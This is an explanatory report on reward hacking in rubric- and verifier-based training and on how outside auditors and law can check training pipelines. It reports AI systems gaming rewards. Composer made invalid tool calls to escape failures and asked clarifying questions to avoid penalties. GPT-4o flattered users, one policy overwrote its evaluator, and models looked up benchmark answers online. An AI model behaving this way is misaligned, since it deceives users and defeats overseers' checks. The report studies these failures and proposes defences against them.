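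A language model sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, like the two symptoms in the example. In 35%, it treated something implied as if the answer stated it, and in 29% it accepted a related or vaguer point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

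Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In the weak medical run, it was narrowest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score peaked. Moya and colleagues' theorem still applies, so no signal computed from the training record alone can guarantee detection. This one probably worked because the model could already meet most criteria when shown them. Before training, it scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it.

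The panel's verdicts are less certain than these comparisons suggest. The researchers tested the judges on about 3,200 criteria labelled by medical experts, using macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong training judge (gpt-oss-120b) scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15% to 21% of its new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

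### When the rubric leaves something out

For the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models also compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

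| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Scores rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 26% to 60% of the available points. Longer answers also contained more false claims, although the proportion of claims that were false was no higher in answers that met more criteria.

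The 78.4% depends partly on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the rubric encouraged. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight rewards avoiding faults, a majority of the judges preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the 718 comparisons without a tie. Doctors did not take part in either evaluation, and the researchers have not yet tested whether adding penalties to the rubric would close the gap.

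One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), removes some criteria at random at every training step, so the policy cannot keep optimising for the same checklist. It cannot add missing criteria, so it seems better suited to dealing with errors by the judge than with omissions from the rubric. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to study when a policy starts to exploit them.

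### How accurately judges apply one criterion

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 3,486 decisions about whether an answer met a single criterion. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. Guessing therefore scores 50%, and J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

| Test set | Lowest | Highest | Range of J |
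|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 89.9% (Qwen3-235B) | 0.28 to 0.80 |
| Hard | 55.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 84.8% (o3) | 0.11 to 0.70 |

Both sets contain only criteria on which four judges initially disagreed, so accuracy on ordinary criteria should be higher. o3's top score on the hard set may be inflated, because o3 was one of the two models whose agreement determined the labels. When people checked 160 labels, they agreed with 85%. The benchmark covers general instructions and leaves out specialised fields such as medicine and law.

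How a developer runs the judge affects its accuracy almost as much as the choice of model. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 63.4% when it graded a whole checklist at once without giving reasons, and 82.2% when it graded one criterion at a time and explained each verdict. The second method costs more because it needs a separate call for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges graded each whole rubric in one call.

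### Cheap judges that trained good models

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is more optimistic about imperfect judges. It screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics. Three frontier models then scored the trained models. Those trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight judge, scored on average only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge tested. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges.

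The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard part of HealthBench, where it scored 0.16 before training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judges | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |

The paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures imply a J of about 0.55 for the Qwen3 8B judge and 0.08 for LFM2. Yet training with the Qwen3 judge ruined the policy, while training with LFM2 improved it slightly. The researchers have not found the cause, and some of the differences may be due to chance because there were no controlled repeat runs.

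The reference judges can also be wrong. All three gave the same verdict on only 81.5% of criteria. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but a sample that small could still miss an error rate of almost 6%.

These results do not contradict Mahmoud and colleagues' findings about omissions, because the reference judges scored the policies with rubrics. All three judges can give full marks to an answer that meets every criterion but adds a false claim. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model would have looked like a success on this test, since its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316.

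Answer length is another reason for caution. In the legal and financial runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The paper did not test whether the added length was useful detail or reward hacking. The legal evidence is especially limited, with 225 training tasks and 55 evaluation tasks.

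### Training a customer-service agent

In customer service, the replies that human operators have already written could serve as reference answers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 8,680 factual claims from such replies about a referral programme at the company T-Tech. A quarter lacked full support in the documents and records available to the AI agent. Many of those claims may have been true, since about half of the unresolved ones concerned missing or incomplete customer records. But an agent trained to imitate the replies would learn to state things it could not check.

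The researchers therefore used only the verified claims as references. The core of their reward is

precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

Precision is the share of the answer's claims supported by evidence the agent looked up. Coverage is the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer includes, adjusted for whether the answer meets the customer's need. An answer with full precision and half coverage earns a reward of 0.65, while one with half precision and full coverage earns 0.5. In an earlier experiment that rewarded coverage alone, a judge flagged 76.7% of text answers for hallucination, meaning unsupported claims, distorted claims, or broken response rules. Rewarding precision alone reduced this to 24.8%, but the share of outcomes that met the customer's need dropped from 86.8% to 61.8%.

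Professional assessors then reviewed 674 of the agent's answers. They found recurring errors, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, or leaving out when a bonus would arrive. The researchers turned ten of these errors into specific penalties, a kind of criterion that was rare in the medical rubrics. These penalties, along with one for missing the customer's need, replaced a general score for following the rules. The share of answers flagged fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the agent also answered more often.

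A nine-day randomised trial compared several agents with the company's existing scripted bot, which closed 63.3% of conversations without an operator.

| Agent | Offline answers flagged for hallucination | Conversations closed without an operator | Critical errors in expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8–17.5% | 85.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 13.6% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, with a reward for matching operators' templates | 23.5% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
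| GRPO, final version | 8.6% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

An offline judge had ranked the template version above the final one in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties, but the template version closed fewer conversations and made more critical errors. In a second trial, the final version closed 80.8% of conversations. Closing a conversation does not mean solving the customer's problem, but repeat contact within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% with the scripted bot to 28.9%.

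Agents that change customers' records need checks on the steps they take to reach the result. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench grades the final state of the database and a set of statements about the task. An agent that issues the correct refund without first confirming the customer's identity could pass, unless one of the statements covers that step. AppWorld's tests missed duplicate payment requests for a similar reason. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second model review each change before it reaches the database and block any that break the rules. This protects customers while the agent is in use but does not correct a training reward that ignored the missing step.

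### The GPT-4o update

Developers who train on users' ratings don't need to write a rubric, but people may reward answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, but developers use similar reward signals to train reasoning models.

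OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined changes in how user feedback, memory and fresher data were used, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

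An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.3 lower for a flattering answer than for an honest one, while the reward from users' ratings is 0.4 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.16 lower overall (−0.24 + 0.08). With equal weights, it scores 0.05 higher (−0.15 + 0.20). Changing the weights would therefore make training start to favour flattery, even though neither signal had changed. OpenAI's account does not include the real weights or a measurement of how much each change contributed.

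The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

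The rollout finished on April 25. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began a full rollback on April 28. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

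### Later cases with live users and personalities

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model Composer directly on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the model exploited this reward. In one, the training system discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

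Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In an A/B test of an earlier version, Composer 1.5, this kind of training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to finish a task are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is plausible for code that fails to run but less convincing for advice, since GPT-4o's users gave good ratings to the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew.

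OpenAI's GPT-5 models show that such a reward can affect answers it was not applied to. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. To find the cause, OpenAI compared rewards for answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The personality reward was higher for answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to the latter.

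OpenAI first investigated the habit in November 2025 but found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 several months later. By then, the company had begun training GPT-5.5. A tendency to reassure people who should see a doctor would be much harder for an auditor to find than an odd word, which is easy to search for.

### Rare harms, vulnerable users and changing rules

T-Tech's assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments from the second trial (95% interval: 0.3% to 1.6%). A sample of this size gives good evidence about common errors but would probably miss a harm that affected only two of the 17,745 conversations the agent handled in eight days.

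Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If an update improves answers by 0.1 points for 99% of users and worsens them by 5 points for the other 1%, the average still rises by 0.049 points. The results for medical, legal and service models are averages, so they cannot show whether a small group, such as people in a crisis, gets worse advice after training.

Local policy may also change after training. T-Tech's agent looks up the rules in a set of documents, so editors can change a rule without retraining the agent. However, its training penalties reflect the rules in force during training, and trials of eight and nine days are too short to show how it handles many changes. A developer could test this by changing a rule after training and counting the answers that still follow the old one.

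There is even less evidence about long conversations. The rubric studies reward one answer at a time, and Composer usually receives feedback within an hour. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. T-Tech tracks repeat contact for longer, over 48 hours, but some bad medical or legal advice causes harm months later.

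## Records, outside auditors and legal duties

If bad advice causes harm months after a model gave it, an investigator may want to know what the model's training rewarded. The developer holds most of that information, so an outsider can check a verifier only through records the developer kept and agrees to share.

### What the record should contain

Gupta and Joshi end their review of verifier errors by proposing a reporting protocol. They wrote it to make research papers comparable, but it also covers much of what an outside auditor needs. The last column lists what else an auditor would need before a company deploys the model.

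| Part of the record | Gupta and Joshi's protocol | Additions for an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and forms of answer covered; for judges, the output limit and whether they grade criteria separately | A hash of the software and prompts that actually ran |
| Reference data | Audited reference answers | The origin of each answer, test or rubric, and every correction |
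| Error rates | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; share of invalid responses | The number of prompts as well as answers, and who labelled them |
| Adversarial tests | Attacks on model-based verifiers | Attacks on programs too, with the attacker's name, access and number of attempts |
| Verdicts | Released verdicts and code | The full answer, the extracted answer and any crash behind each verdict |
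| Repairs | – | Date, cause, tests of the repair, and rewards given before it |
| New audits | – | The events that trigger one |

A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can use it to confirm that the verifier under test is the one used in training. The record should include the extraction settings because Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can shift a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

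Error rates need to be measured on the policy's own answers because the rates depend on both the problems and the model. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A single average would hide that difference, and the average would change if training moved to harder problems. A clean result midway through a run also does not rule out later problems. In one experiment in the review, a policy tried to overwrite its evaluator, failed, stopped trying for a while, and later succeeded.

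The number of prompts affects how wide the interval for J should be. When a model answered each prompt eight times, the checker's failures on those eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, although Gupta and Joshi note that prompt difficulty may explain part of this. The formula that Kohli used for panels of judges gives 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent checks per prompt. An audit of 800 answers to 100 prompts would therefore be equivalent to about 170 independent labels, and an interval that treated all 800 as independent would be much too narrow.

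The protocol also includes reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward, results for both the best and the final checkpoint, and a breakdown by problem. The breakdown matters because averages can hide serious losses. In a study of three models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answers, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became newly solvable, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Developers who train a new model on another model's answers should filter those answers for actual correctness, because the new model can inherit reward hacking from them.

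Gupta and Joshi want the grader used for the final evaluation reported separately from the training verifier. That grader also needs protection. The US standards agency NIST warned in late 2025 that scoring functions have to capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the model under test. It cites the testing company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

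Keeping the answers takes little storage. If each of the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1's run took up 40 kilobytes, the whole set would need about 210 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. Privacy is a harder problem when the prompts contain customers' medical or financial details. A developer may have to remove those details or let the auditor read the records only on the developer's premises.

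### When to audit again

The developer needs new labels after further training, because certificates lapse when the policy changes. After changing the checker version, judge model or judge prompt, the developer should rescore the stored answers and repeat the adversarial tests. If someone corrects a reference answer, the developer should find out how many rewards were based on the wrong one. A new type of task needs its own audit.

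Some faults develop without any such event, so a developer also needs a routine check with an alarm level fixed in advance. Suppose the last full audit found that 1% of accepted answers were wrong. Each month, experts label 300 new accepted answers, and eight or more errors trigger another full audit. If the error rate is still 1%, a false alarm occurs about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 4%, the check detects the rise more than nine times in ten, but it detects a rise to 2% only about one time in four. Detecting small increases more reliably requires a larger sample or a lower alarm level, which would cause more false alarms.

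### An assurance case for a claims assistant

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. In this invented example, an assistant tells an insurer's customers whether damage to their homes seems to be covered and which documents to send. Employees still decide every payment. A supplier built the assistant on another company's reasoning model and trained it further with a language-model judge and a rubric.

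| Claim | Evidence | Is the link supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge applies the rubric correctly | Experts labelled 400 of the starting policy's answers | Partly: nobody labelled answers from the end of training |
| The rubric describes good claims handling | The insurer's claims staff reviewed it | **No:** it has no penalty for discouraging a valid claim |
| Training did not reward an exploit | The supplier states that it saw no reward hacking | **No:** the supplier kept no verdicts and had no outside labels |
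| At most 2% of answers about cover are wrong | Experts labelled 600 random answers from a trial and found three errors | Yes: the 95% upper bound is 1.3% |
| At most one conversation in 2,000 discourages a valid claim | None of the same 600 answers did so | **No:** the sample is too small |
| These results will hold after updates | The contract requires notice of a new base model | Partly: the supplier can change the assistant's instructions without notice |

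The insurer tested the finished assistant on its own customers' questions, so the evidence for the 2% limit would hold even if the verifier had been poor. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the training records concern only the developer and spend the whole budget on tests like this one.

Rare harms are the main reason to want the records anyway. Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 conversations a year and wrongly discourages customers from claiming in 20 of them, or one in 2,000. A random sample of 600 conversations would miss this fault 74% of the time. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the insurer would need to label about 6,000 conversations and find no cases.

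The supplier's records could help the insurer choose which conversations to label. If stored verdicts showed that the judge had often given full marks to short answers saying "not covered", the insurer could focus its labelling on conversations with such answers. If these made up 5% of all conversations and included all 20 cases, the rate among them would be one in 100, and about 300 labels would be enough to test for it. This helps only if the cases are among those conversations, so the insurer should still label some of the others.

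Two of the unsupported links are straightforward to fix. The supplier can add the missing penalty, retrain the assistant and have experts label answers from the new final policy. It can also store the judge's verdicts in the next run. It cannot recover the last run's verdicts, but it could run the old judge on newly sampled answers if it kept the judge's exact version and instructions.

### What European law requires

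Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, give part of it to companies that build products on those models, and provide the rest on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, as the European Commission explains. The Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities, and *Annex XII* lists those for the downstream companies. Annex XII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers much less about training.

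| Information | For the authorities, on request | For companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and key design choices, with reasons | Listed | Not listed |
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Listed | Not listed |
| Type, origin and curation of training and test data | Listed | Listed |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources | Listed | Not listed |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing | Listed for models with systemic risk | Not listed |
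| Error rates of verifiers or reward models | Not listed | Not listed |

The duty to describe what the model is designed to optimise for comes closest to covering the reward pipeline. A full description would name the verifiers and reward models and explain how the developer combined their scores. But Annex XI applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and a developer might argue that one sentence about rewarding correct answers is enough. The duties on data could also cover reference answers and preference labels, since developers train on both, but the text does not mention them.

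For models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones, the documentation must also describe any adversarial testing and any alignment or fine-tuning. Describing attacks on the finished model would satisfy the wording of the testing requirement, even if nobody had attacked the graders.

A downstream company might argue for more than the minimum documentation. According to the Commission, the documentation is meant to let the company integrate the model and meet its own legal obligations, and both annexes use the words "at least". The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice (European Commission, 2025) adds that providers may need to take technological developments into account so that the information continues to serve this purpose. But the Act protects trade secrets, and developers regard details of their rewards as valuable ones. The Act also exempts many openly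 licensed models from this documentation unless they have systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission might be able to use this power to inspect verifiers, but the article is about access to the model, so a developer could dispute whether that includes the verifiers used to train it.

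Separate duties apply to finished systems whose use the Act classes as high-risk. These cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The supplier must document what the system is designed to optimise for and how it used other companies' pre-trained models. This documentation would cover the supplier's own rubric and judge, but not necessarily the graders used to train the model it bought.

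None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not private home-insurance claims, so the assistant in the example would probably not be covered. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment also sought to drop a standard plan for monitoring systems after sale and give companies more flexibility. Without a standard plan, buyers would have more reason to specify in their contracts what would trigger a new audit.

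### American commitments and guidance

The newest commitments in the United States are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to several in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

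According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety" and the controls should ensure that models do not access digital systems in unexpected ways. A company could satisfy this language with an auditor who tests only finished models. It could also include the reward pipeline in its internal standards, since faulty graders can teach a model to look for unauthorised access. Several agents in the Avalon-M1 run looked for such access when they downloaded published fixes.

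*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a September statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader promise. He commits the company to embedding outside evaluators, whose job includes helping to assess the alignment of "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". An audit of verifiers would fit within that promise, although Amodei did not mention verifiers.

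In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued the guidance that shaped how American banks handle models they did not build. It expects a bank to validate its use of a vendor's model, ask the vendor for evidence of how the model was developed and tested, and monitor results on its own customers. If the vendor withholds details, the bank should rely more on its own tests. Under this approach, a bank can examine the reward pipeline only as far as the vendor cooperates. The 2011 text predates large language models, so a bank needs to confirm which version of the guidance now applies to it and whether that version covers generative AI.

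In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices. A manufacturer can use such a plan to get advance authorisation for specified changes to its AI software. The plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects on safety. The methods include how the manufacturer will retrain a model, so the agency's review could cover the manufacturer's own verifier. But the plan gives the manufacturer no control over a model that another company retrains, and many hospital assistants, such as those that handle appointments, are not medical devices.

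### Who holds the evidence when a bank or hospital buys a model

A hospital might buy an assistant from a software supplier that built it on a large developer's model. The developer would have the training answers, verdicts and repairs for the base model. The supplier would have the rubric and any labels from its own fine-tuning. The hospital would have the patients' questions, the answers they received and what happened afterwards. Hospital staff would be best placed to notice a harmful answer, but they could not trace it to the reward that encouraged it without records held by the developer and supplier, who may never hear about the harm.

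European documentation duties don't close this gap. The information on the shorter list in Annex XII goes to the company that builds on the model, in this case the supplier. A hospital that only uses the finished product has to ask the supplier for a copy, which need not explain what the training rewarded.

A contract can require more. The hospital could ask for the verifier's error rates on the final policy's answers, notice of changes to the model or its graders, and an investigation of the stored verdicts after a serious incident. In return, it could supply labelled examples of wrong answers from real use, which the developer otherwise has trouble getting. Large customers are most likely to get such terms. A small clinic would have to rely on terms that others negotiated or on an independent reviewer's findings.

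Developers have reasons to prefer outside review to public disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as commercially sensitive and says that some safety information could help malicious actors. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Its evaluators include the nonprofit METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

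### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how this arrangement works. METR studied how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research, so its findings are not evidence about the quality of Anthropic's verifiers. The terms of access are still a useful example because a review of verifiers would need similar ones.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an outside review in which a METR team with the working time of roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. The team's work comes to about 140 working days, which would allow less than one day for each of the 147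 training environments in the Avalon-M1 run. A team of this size could therefore check samples and the developer's own audit records but could not repeat the whole audit.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

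These rights let readers know how much they are taking on trust, but not check the reasoning. That matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For the main measurement, METR estimated that one index of Anthropic's capabilities was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

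Access also revealed differences between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a true figure above two plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

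A developer might similarly publish that reward hacking of its verifiers was rare while its private records contained a wide uncertainty interval around the rate, or a list of environments it had never checked. An outside reviewer with access to both versions could report the difference if their agreement allowed it. The reviewer and developer could agree in advance on figures the reviewer may always publish, such as the number of answers sampled, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the fraction of training the audit covered. These figures would reveal little about how to build a competing model.

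Such an agreement would also help with a problem raised in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks outside auditing is valuable but worries that discussion of it is ahead of the science, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Claims about a model's general alignment are not yet testable in this way. An auditor with access to the answers and enough expert labels could test a narrower claim, such as that at most 1% of accepted answers in a random sample of the final policy's work were wrong.

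It is also hard to ensure that auditors are independent. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. SE Gyges argues that METR still falls short of the standard for accountants, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR disclosed both facts itself. SE Gyges also objects that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can reach unwelcome conclusions, but the objection that Anthropic controls METR's access still stands.

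Public bodies may not get to see the redacted evidence either. Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company declined on the grounds that publication could help other developers. In a letter of 4 December 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but argued that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.
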